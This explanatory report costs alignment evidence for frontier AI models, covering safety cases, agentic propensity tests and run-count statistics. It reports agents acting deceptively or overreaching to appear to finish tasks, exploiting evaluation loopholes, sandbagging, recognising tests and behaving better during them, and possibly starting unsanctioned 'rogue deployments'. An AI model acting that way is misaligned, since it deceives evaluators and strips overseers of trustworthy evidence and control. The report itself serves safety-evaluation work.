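# The rising cost of gathering evidence about AI alignment, compared with training budgets

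## What counts as evidence of alignment, and what has to be paid for

An AI model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developers intend. Alignment evidence consists of observations that bear on whether it will behave that way, rather than on what it is able to do. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gather this evidence on their own models. Government safety institutes and independent evaluators also gather it. Independent evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test models or review the developer's safety claims, and METR, a nonprofit, is among the best known. Assurance spending is the money, computing and staff time that all these groups put into gathering and checking evidence that a model is safe. How much they need to spend depends a good deal on which argument the evidence has to support, and that argument has changed since 2024.

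### From weak models to well-behaved ones

A developer that wants to justify releasing a model can write a safety case, a tool borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. A safety case states the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's illustrative sketch, a developer opens a model to anyone with a free online account and argues that its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.

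The sketch relies on an inability argument, the claim that the model is safe because it lacks the skills to cause serious harm. A developer might argue that a model which fails at basic laboratory planning cannot guide anyone to a biological weapon. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. A red team, a group of experts who think like attackers, lists the ways users or the model itself could cause a disaster if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks so that a model which fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer trains the model on these tasks to draw out whatever skill it has, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also defend the assumptions that such training reliably brings out hidden skill, that the model will not acquire the missing skill while in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real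 attackers. The last assumption is hard to defend because an attacker may build a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions) than the testers thought of.

This argument is still convenient for whoever pays for the evidence. If the model fails at a proxy task, the argument applies whatever the model's motives are, so nobody has to find out what the model would do if it could.

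Developers are less able to cite a model's weakness as evidence that it is safe. In October 2025, Anthropic was moderately confident both that its model Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Six months later, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions under consideration, and that limits on its access could not by themselves rule out any of them. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), also quoted the company as less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model,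 because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. A test that every new model passes cannot show that any of them is too weak to be dangerous, and METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that its own task suite is nearly used up as well.

Clymer and colleagues had expected developers to move through a sequence of this kind. After inability arguments, developers would use control arguments, claiming that monitoring and restrictions would stop a capable model from doing harm. They would then use trustworthiness arguments, claiming that the model could do harm but reliably will not. Control can suffice for a while, but *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that it too requires the model's capabilities to stay below some threshold. Beyond that threshold, the developer has to show how the model tends to behave.

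The older argument, that models are incapable of serious harm, is still used but now supports less of the case for safety. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its discussion of misalignment by claiming that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later claims that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also relies partly on limits to what models can do. METR judged that AI agents inside four large developers plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months. Capable models may also deliberately hold back during a test, so a low score no longer proves weakness, and even an inability argument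 needs some evidence about the model's behaviour.

It is harder to show that an AI system is trustworthy than to show that it is weak. Clymer and colleagues point out that conditions in use differ from those in testing, and that some inputs that trigger catastrophic misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur among millions of users. METR adds a third obstacle, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR states that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better during tests.

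### The kinds of evidence

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capability as what a model can do and propensity as what it tends to do. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, puts a model under pressure, gives it access to misaligned tools and records whether it uses them. In its results, general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure, so developers cannot substitute capability scores for propensity evaluations.

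In an agentic evaluation, a model uses tools, such as a computer, to finish a task that takes many steps. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, the model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. MirrorCode measures capability, whereas *PropensityBench* uses an agentic set-up to measure propensity. Much of the costly evidence comes from agentic tests of propensity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish, or to appear to finish. To observe that behaviour, a tester has to set hard tasks and let the model work through them.

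Red-teaming is a search, by people or by AI, for inputs and situations that make a model misbehave. For example, a tester might reword a forbidden request a hundred ways until the model complies with one version. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best current practice mixes automated and manual attacks, and red teams still sometimes miss vulnerabilities. A search that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence of alignment when less effort went into it.

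Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. METR, for example, is exploring probes that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is reasoning about being tested. In expert review, people with the relevant skills read the developer's argument and, where they can, the records behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did such a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report, and called it "relatively lightweight".

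Developers combine these kinds of evidence. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing. But some evidence carries more weight than others. When METR judged whether agents inside the four developers might attempt harm, it looked at real incidents, the incentives that training creates and the companies' own red-teaming, but put little weight on propensity benchmarks. A budget that counts tests without accounting for how far a sceptical reader would trust each one will overstate how much evidence the money buys.

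### What the evidence consumes

Four inputs cost something: computing, skilled labour, calendar time and access to the model.

Computing costs cover running the model and the machines on which it carries out its tasks. Skilled labour is scarcer than it may look. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and who thinks an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Computing can replace some of this labour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, more than any staff could read.

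Calendar time and access are harder to buy. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026), some testers said they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers, and its request limit prevents them from running large evaluations before release. Access also includes getting answers from the developer's staff, and so far it depends on the developer's goodwill. Even in METR's exercise with the four developers, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information.

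A dollar budget that looks sound on paper can therefore fail. In an invented example, a tester has money for 500 runs, where a run is one complete attempt by a model at one test task. Each run lasts eight hours and the connection allows ten at once, so the full set needs 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. If the developer grants five days, the tester can complete only 150 runs and can't use the money set aside for the other 350. Testers can avoid this by working out the hours they need before they set the budget.

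### Fixed and repeated costs

Building a test is a fixed cost. Someone has to design the tasks, write the scoring rules, debug the environment and often pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Some other costs recur with every new model, and others with every run.

| Input | Once, to build the test | For each new model | For each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Trial runs to debug the tasks | Trial runs to fit the scaffold | Model processing and task machines |
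| Skilled labour | Task design, scoring rules, human comparison | Adapting the scaffold, analysis, write-up | Reading the record |
| Calendar time | Weeks or months of building | The testing window | The length of the run |
| Access | Often none; a public model will do | Agreement with the developer, staff to answer questions | A share of the request cap |

The cost over the life of a test is then

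total = F + m × (s + n × r)

where F is the cost of building it, m the number of models tested, s the set-up and analysis for each model, n the number of runs per model, and r the cost of one run including the reading of its record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that F is $200,000, s is $30,000, n is 500 and r is $40. Each model adds $50,000, so four models bring the total to $400,000, and building the test accounts for half. Now let the tasks grow longer until a run costs $400, with everything else unchanged. Each model adds $230,000, the total reaches $1.12 million, and the share of the building cost drops to about 18%.

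In practice F would rise as well, since longer tasks take more work to build. The most common error, though, is to treat F as a one-time cost. A test stops being useful when every model passes it or when models learn to recognise it, and then the tester has to build another. If a test will last for only three models, spreading the $200,000 over ten understates the cost per model by about $47,000. Another error is to include only computing costs in r and leave out the hours of the person who reads what the model did.

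### Training runs and research compute

This report compares the cost of gathering evidence about alignment with what developers spend on training, which can mean spending on the final training run or on research compute. The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Research compute is all the computing used to develop models, including the final runs, the experiments that led to them, abandoned attempts and the generation of training data. It excludes the computing used to serve customers.

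The choice matters because the same spending on evidence is a larger share of the final run's cost than of the whole research effort's. Counting only the final run also leaves out models that never reach the public. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and it uses one of these, "Model 2", heavily inside the company, so that model needs alignment evidence too.

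An outsider cannot tell whether the computing behind a safety test was counted in the training budget, the assurance budget or both unless the company keeps some record of what each job was for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job with its type, for example research and development, serving customers, internal use or monitoring.

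### Two questions about cost

"Is safety spending keeping up?" runs together two questions that can have different answers.

1. Growth: does the cost of alignment evidence of a given strength grow faster than training spending?
2. Coverage: does actual spending on alignment evidence cover that cost?

"Of a given strength" means that the claim, the tolerated risk and the level of confidence stay the same from year to year. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a period of use. We can't measure growth in cost by comparing the price of a quick check one year with the price of a thorough one the next. For coverage, the standard has to be whatever the current model requires. This may be stricter than last year's standard, because Clymer and colleagues advise regulators to tolerate less risk where the possible harm is greater.

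Suppose a developer's training spending doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion while the cost of adequate evidence rises from $20 million to $80 million. That cost has risen from 1% of training spending to 2%, but the developer still covers it if it spends $100 million on evidence, or 2.5% of its training budget. A rival that spends only 0.5% of its training budget on evidence falls short, even if the cost of adequate evidence stays at 1% of its training spending.

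A small share of the training budget can be enough, because the cost of a test depends on the length of its tasks, the number of runs and the hours people spend on it, none of which has to rise in step with the budget. Even a large share can fall short if nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen building blocks for safety cases on practicality, strength and scalability, and none earned full marks on all three. They thought the main ways of showing that a model is not merely waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would probably need fundamental research advances. If so, a developer can fund the research but cannot yet estimate what the evidence will cost.

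## The price of running one long agentic test

Testers usually rent the model they test. They send text to the developer's servers and pay by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than an average word. In an agentic evaluation they also pay for the machines on which the agent works and for a person or another model to grade the result. The bill for putting one model through a suite of tasks is

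bill = tasks × runs per task × (tokens × price per token + computing for the test environment + grading)

The part in brackets is r, the cost of one run in the lifetime formula, and n is tasks × runs per task. A tester looking for rare behaviour needs many runs per task, and each extra run adds r to the total cost.

### What drives each term

At each step of an agent's run, the scaffold sends the model the task and the whole history so far, the model replies with a command, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the history. If each step adds *a* tokens and the run lasts *S* steps, the model reads about *a* × *S*² / 2 tokens in total, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens read. At 2,000 tokens a step, the model reads about 2.55 million tokens in a 50-step run and about 10.1 million in a 100-step run.

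Measurements are consistent with the direction of this arithmetic. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reports 24 runs of about 24 steps each, in which the models read 35.6 million tokens and wrote 405,000.

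Caching and shorter histories slow the growth in price. Providers charge less for cached input, meaning text that their servers have recently processed, and 78.6% of the input in those 24 runs came from the cache. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, the share was 68%. The scaffold can also shorten the history by summarising it or starting a fresh session. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that several short sessions can outperform one long session on the same token budget, partly because a long history makes agents behave worse. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves after many hours in one continuous session can't save money this way, because the long history is part of the test.

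The cost of the test environment grows with the length of the test. It may be small for office or coding tasks, but agents that do AI research need graphics processors (GPUs). *ResearchGym* (2026) estimates over $300 for model use and another $360 for GPU time. *Infrathon* (2026), where agents optimise the software that AI systems run on, allows up to 24 hours per task and on some tasks gives one GPU to the agent and seven to the automated judge. If both keep their GPUs for the full 24 hours, one run takes 192 GPU-hours, or $480 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour.

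A slow model raises the machine cost of a test even if its tokens are cheap, because the tester pays for the machine while the agent waits for the model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed 15 models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The time per step ranged from 23 to 141 seconds, and agents spent 48% to 76% of each run waiting for the model.

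Grading costs vary the most. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* compares four automated graders, all built on the same inexpensive model. Grading the 24 runs once cost between $9.81 and $80.92, depending on the grader, while producing them cost $14.36. In *PersonaCUABench*, by contrast, the judges and simulated users together cost about $202, and the agents cost $4,737.

| Term | When tasks get longer | When the tested model's price rises |
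|---|---|---|
| Tokens × price | Grows faster than the number of steps, unless the scaffold trims the history | Grows in proportion |
| Test environment | Grows with hours on the clock | No change, but a slower model occupies the machines for longer |
| Grading | Grows with the length of the record and the number of criteria | No change, unless the same model does the grading |

To fill in the formula, a tester should run a small pilot at full task length with the scaffold planned for the real test. The tester should log new input, cached input and output separately, because each has its own price, along with clock time and the grader's tokens. The average should include failed runs. A common error is to pilot on short tasks and scale up in proportion, which underestimates the cost whenever the history grows. Pricing all input at the list rate overestimates it.

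### What testers have paid

Nearly all public accounts of these costs come from capability benchmarks. A propensity evaluation on similar tasks would use similar amounts of tokens and machine time, but grading would probably cost more, because a script can't check whether the agent misled anyone as easily as it can check whether a program passes its tests.

In the best-known account, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. One pass through the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, and one pass through the most expensive cost over $450. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the most expensive benchmark because they expected running it to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later counted about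 $46,000 for 242 passes, after the leaderboard had grown. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the data covered 29,923 runs and 54 models by October 2026, but that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were still missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

Those are mostly short tasks and 2025 models, so the $1.84 figure is now out of date. Two other older benchmarks better show the structure of a long run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, which works on shared records of AI evaluations, gives prices for both.

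*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Each attempt is allowed 12 hours on a machine with one GPU. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour run by OpenAI's o1 model costs $400 in tokens, plus $66 for automated grading. At the article's rate of $1.50 an hour, the GPU adds $18. One run therefore costs $484, and one attempt at each paper costs $9,680 in total, which the article rounds to about $9,500.

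MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. According to *MLE-bench* (2024), each attempt may last 24 hours on one GPU, so a pass through all 75 takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens in one pass. The EvalEval article estimates that the GPUs cost $2,700 and the whole pass about $5,500, or $73 per attempt. GPUs account for about half of the total, compared with 4% in PaperBench, so a budget based on PaperBench's proportions would allow far too little for MLE-bench's GPUs.

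Newer models and longer tasks cost more. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each model attempted each task three times in June and July 2026, for a total of 756 runs. The scores below range from 0 to 1, and the costs are for one run at list price, with no discount for cached input.

| Model | Mean cost of a run | Average score | Average of the best of three |
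|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $89.90 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| GLM-5.2 | $33.00 | 0.682 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.5 | $16.50 | 0.663 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $4.30 | 0.502 | 0.668 |
| LongCat-2.0 | $3.90 | 0.572 | 0.674 |

Token counts alone were a poor predictor of these costs. GLM-5.2 used about nine times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.5 (29.4 million versus 3.2 million) but cost only twice as much.

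The study cost about $100,000 in model use, and the 756 runs don't account for most of it. At the listed prices, running each of the five models in the table 108 times cost about $16,000 in total. Even if the other two models had each cost as much as Claude Opus 4.7, the total would have stayed under $36,000. The rest must have gone on follow-up experiments, in which the team changed the scaffold or gave agents lessons from earlier runs. A budget for alignment evidence also needs money for follow-up experiments, because finding the cause of a suspicious result usually takes more runs.

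The most recent figures come from the two versions of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. The first (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a limit of 90 minutes per task and reported averages of 9.8 million tokens and $10.80. The second, published in October 2026, doubled the limit to three hours, and the average cost rose to $48.40. The team also changed the models and added tasks, so the extra time explains only part of the increase. The best performer, GPT-6-astra, spent about $101 per task it solved and $664 per task it did not. It solved 37 of the 77 tasks, so one attempt at all of them would cost about $30,000.

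Failed runs cost more than successful ones because a stuck agent keeps working until time runs out. They may also be the most useful evidence about alignment, because hard tasks are where METR saw agents deceive and overreach.

### When more spending bought no better score

The scaffold can change the cost of a test as much as the model does. The EvalEval article cites Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33. On a web-navigation benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold, which scored 40%, and $171 to run GPT-5 with another, which scored 42%. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so this comparison doesn't show which of them caused the extra cost.

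The same scaffold can increase token use with one model and reduce it with another. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's use from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens per task in one test but lowered a Claude Opus model's use. On a separate set of computer-use tasks, Qwen completed 8.3% with the scaffold and 2.8% without it. A tester who changes the model therefore has to repeat the pilot, even if the scaffold stays the same.

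Extra reasoning often did not improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Extra hardware can also fail to help. In *MLE-bench*, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with one GPU, 10.2% with two and 9.1% with none, differences within the margin of error. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

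Starace and colleagues compared several models' grading with human grading. The o1 model scored 0.84 on a standard measure of accuracy and cost $830 per paper, while o3-mini scored 0.83 and cost $66. Using o1 instead of o3-mini would have added more than $15,000 to a 20-paper evaluation.

The value of longer runs is harder to judge. In PaperBench, o1's score mostly stopped rising after the first hour of a 36-hour run. By one count, GPT-6-astra solved 36 tasks on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 34 of them within an hour. But across all 15 models on that benchmark, 42% of solutions came after the first hour, and a one-hour limit would have moved Tencent's hy4 from fourth place to ninth. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, the number of tokens needed to gain one more percentage point rose roughly tenfold as agents approached their ceiling.

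Testers can reasonably stop a run when scores flatten if they are measuring capability, but this is risky if they want evidence about alignment, because an agent that has stopped making honest progress may start looking for another way to get the reward. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li and colleagues examined the best of three solutions for each model and task, and found that 16 of these 252 solutions exploited a loophole in the evaluation. Testers can set the time limit from a pilot that records both when the score stops rising and when misbehaviour first appears.

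### Are agents' costs outrunning their abilities?

METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Horizons have doubled every few months. Analysts using METR's data have reached opposite conclusions about whether the cost of each hour of that work has also risen.

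The pessimistic calculation starts from METR's curves of how a model's horizon lengthens as the spending cap on each task rises. Every curve eventually flattens, and dividing the cap at about that point by the horizon gives an hourly cost. Among 2025 models, this was about $13 for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. If that pattern continued, new models would reach longer horizons at prices few users could pay. However, the sample was small, and the curves for GPT-5 and o3 used o1's token prices as a stand-in, which probably made both look too expensive.

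The optimistic calculation divides the token cost of individual successful runs, on tasks close to each model's horizon, by the cost of a person doing the same task. For frontier models the result is roughly 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Capping the spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed the growth in horizons.

The optimistic calculation seems the better guide to what a typical successful run costs. A spending cap has to cover the most expensive tasks that raise the horizon, many of which are much longer than the horizon itself. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range required a cap above $10. Counting only successes also has a drawback, since models may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks. Including failed runs raises the ratio for reasoning models such as o1 and o3.

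In *The Price of Progress* (2026, first released in November 2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated what it cost to run models on three fixed benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Two consist of science and mathematics questions, and the third of software repairs. The cost of running the best-performing model at any given time through a benchmark once rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, although the data on software repairs are too sparse to rule out no fall. Both trends can hold because the newest models use far more computing to gain a few more points. In the paper's illustration, the price of computing falls tenfold while a 1% improvement needs 100 times as much of it, so the best result costs ten times more.

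These findings are consistent because each compares cost with something different. Suppose a skilled person costs $100 an hour and a model always costs 3% of that. A two-hour task then costs $6 with the model, and a 32-hour task costs $96. If the longest task a model can manage doubles in length every three months, it grows sixteenfold in a year, and so does the cost of a run at that length, but the run still costs 3% of what the human labour would. Meanwhile, a user who only wants last year's level of performance pays less for it.

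Testers have less room to save money than most users because they need the newest model, often need tasks long enough to strain it, and pay for failed runs. This makes the 3% figure close to a minimum for the token term. The rising cost of frontier models is a better guide to how that term will change than the falling price of fixed performance. The falling price does help with grading, as long as a model of last year's quality is still good enough to judge what this year's model did.

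### One suite, two task lengths

Suppose a tester plans five runs of each of 50 tasks, or 250 runs in total. Each task would take a skilled person one hour in the first version of the test and 40 hours in the second. The figures below are invented but close to the measurements above.

1. *Steps.* The agent needs 50 steps for a one-hour task and 2,000 for a 40-hour task. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 of them written by the model.
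2. *Input tokens.* The short run reads 2.55 million tokens. The long run can't keep its full history, which would grow to 4 million tokens, so the scaffold summarises and starts afresh every 100 steps. That makes 20 sessions of 10.1 million tokens, or 202 million in total. At an average price of $1 per million, after discounts for cached text, the input costs $2.55 and $202.
3. *Output tokens.* The model writes 25,000 tokens in the short run and 1 million in the long one. At $20 per million, that costs $0.50 and $20.
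4. *Test environment.* A step takes 36 seconds, so the runs last 30 minutes and 20 hours. A machine at $1.50 an hour costs $0.75 and $30.
5. *Grading.* An automated grader reads the full record five times, once for each criterion, at $2 per million tokens. The records hold 100,000 and 4 million tokens, so grading costs $1 and $40.

| | One-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $3.05 | $222 |
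| Test environment | $0.75 | $30 |
| Grading | $1.00 | $40 |
| One run | $4.80 | $292 |
| 250 runs | $1,200 | $73,000 |

The tasks are 40 times longer, but the bill is about 61 times higher. A tester who multiplied the first bill by 40 would budget $48,000 and run out of money with about a third of the runs still to do. A tester who counted only tokens would leave out $70 of the cost of each long run. If the developer then releases a model at three times the token price, only the token cost changes, but it is large enough to raise the total for the long version to $184,000.

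With ten runs in parallel, the short version takes 12.5 hours and the long one takes nearly 21 days, which is longer than the few days some outside testers get before a release.

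## How many runs it takes to rule out rare misbehaviour

Measuring a capability takes relatively few runs. About 100 are enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, and one odd run changes the result by a single point. Evidence of alignment takes more runs because misbehaviour may be rare and one instance can matter. If an agent deletes its operators' logs once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs will miss this about nine times out of ten. A company that starts 50,000 runs a day would still have about 50 such deletions a day.

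### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* runs are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, the tester sets that probability to 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

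*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

The rule is an old one in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to eight public sets of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set reviewed, the limit is 0.14%. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 times would have a 73% chance of giving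 no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT set.

Single prompts are cheap enough that a tester can write more of them. For agentic tests, the cost of a bound is 3/*p* times the cost of one run. The table uses the invented 40-hour task from the previous section and two run costs that Li and colleagues measured in *Beyond Final Scores*. The two measured costs cover only model use.

| Test | One run | Bound of 1 in 100 (300 runs) | Bound of 1 in 1,000 (3,000 runs) | Bound of 1 in 100,000 (300,000 runs) |
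|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, limits of 2 to 12 hours | $4.30 | $1,290 | $12,900 | $1.29 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same tasks | $90 | $27,000 | $270,000 | $27 million |
| 40-hour task | $292 | $87,600 | $876,000 | $87.6 million |

A tester can't save money by running the cheap model instead, because a clean record from that model is no evidence about the expensive one. Running the 40-hour task 3,000 times, with ten runs in parallel, would also take 250 days.

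The more people will use a model, the tighter the bound on its failure rate has to be. For a 95% chance of no failures in *N* uses, the failure rate must be below about 0.05/*N*, and establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 60*N* clean runs. Nobody will run 60 tests for every real use, so counting clean runs can support a claim that misbehaviour is uncommon, but for a widely used model it can't support a claim that a catastrophe will not happen even once.

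Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs if none fail, 4,740 if one fails and 6,300 if two fail. At $90 a run, that costs $270,000, $427,000 and $567,000 respectively. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI control policies in simulated environments, notes that the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It recommends adding runs only while the target still looks reachable. A common error is to check repeatedly and stop as soon as the bound looks good enough, which makes the real confidence lower than the stated 95%. Testers can avoid this by fixing the checkpoints in advance and using a statistical method that allows for repeated checks. If the behaviour is serious enough, a single failure is enough to conclude the test, and the money should go on finding out why it happened.

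### Runs that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but testers often repeat the same tasks to see whether agents succeed consistently. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that agents' performance on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when they must succeed in all eight runs. Repeating every run eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and that of one agent's PaperBench evaluation from $9,500 to more than $75,000.

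If every τ-bench task had the same 60% chance of success, an agent would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. The actual figure is 25%, which is possible only if agents succeed far more reliably on some tasks than on others. Eight runs of one task therefore reveal a lot about that task but much less about the rest.

Misbehaviour can cluster in the same way. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which gives a rough idea of the damage:

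effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per task. The correlation ρ is 0 if two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. Suppose a tester runs 30 tasks 100 times each and ρ is 0.2. The 3,000 runs give as much evidence as about 144 independent ones, so the bound is 2.1% instead of 0.1%. Increasing to 10,000 runs per task would bring the total cost to $27 million and lower the bound only to 2.0%. Running 3,000 different tasks once each would give the 0.1% bound for $270,000, plus the cost of building the tasks.

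Running each task once is the efficient way to estimate an average failure rate, but it won't identify which situations are dangerous. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on the StrongREJECT requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording also mattered. When another model reworded a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes in 25 ways, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst wording.

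As *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out, each step an agent takes depends on what came before, so 3,000 runs of 50 steps should not be counted as 150,000 separate trials. The paper adds that safety layers built on the same model tend to fail together. If an agent misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000 and a monitor built on the same model misses 1 case in 1,000, the chance of unnoticed misbehaviour may be well above one in a million.

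### Tests that differ from real use

The bound applies only to the kinds of situation that the test samples. Suppose 1% of real use is in situations that the test left out. The agent could misbehave every time in those situations without affecting the test results. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate in real use could still be as high as about 1.1%, with 0.1% from the tested situations and 1% from the others. Another 297,000 clean runs would reduce this only to about 1.0%.

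Evaluation awareness also wastes runs. If a model recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, only 1,500 of the 3,000 clean runs are evidence about what it does when it thinks the situation is real, so the bound doubles to 0.2%. If it recognises every test, the tester learns nothing about its behaviour outside tests, however many runs there are. In practice the tester doesn't know exactly what share of tests the model recognises, and the tests it doesn't recognise may not be typical.

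Graders also miss some misbehaviour. Angell and colleagues used AI judges, and warn that these judges make mistakes and that a strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour they don't detect.

A tester can roughly quantify most of these problems before setting the budget. Suppose the tester wants to show that the model misbehaves in at most 1 in 1,000 runs, and each run costs $90.

1. Start with the rule of three, which gives 3,000 runs.
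2. Divide by the share of failures that the grader catches. At 80%, this makes 3,750.
3. Divide by the share of runs that the model does not recognise as tests. At 50%, this makes 7,500.
4. Multiply by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ. With two runs per task and ρ at 0.2, this makes 9,000 runs on 4,500 tasks.
5. Multiply by the cost of a run, which gives $810,000.

The result is three times the price given by the rule of three alone. The shares in steps 2 and 3 are estimates, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with more pessimistic ones. No step corrects for situations missing from the test, so the tester should list known gaps next to the bound.

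### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

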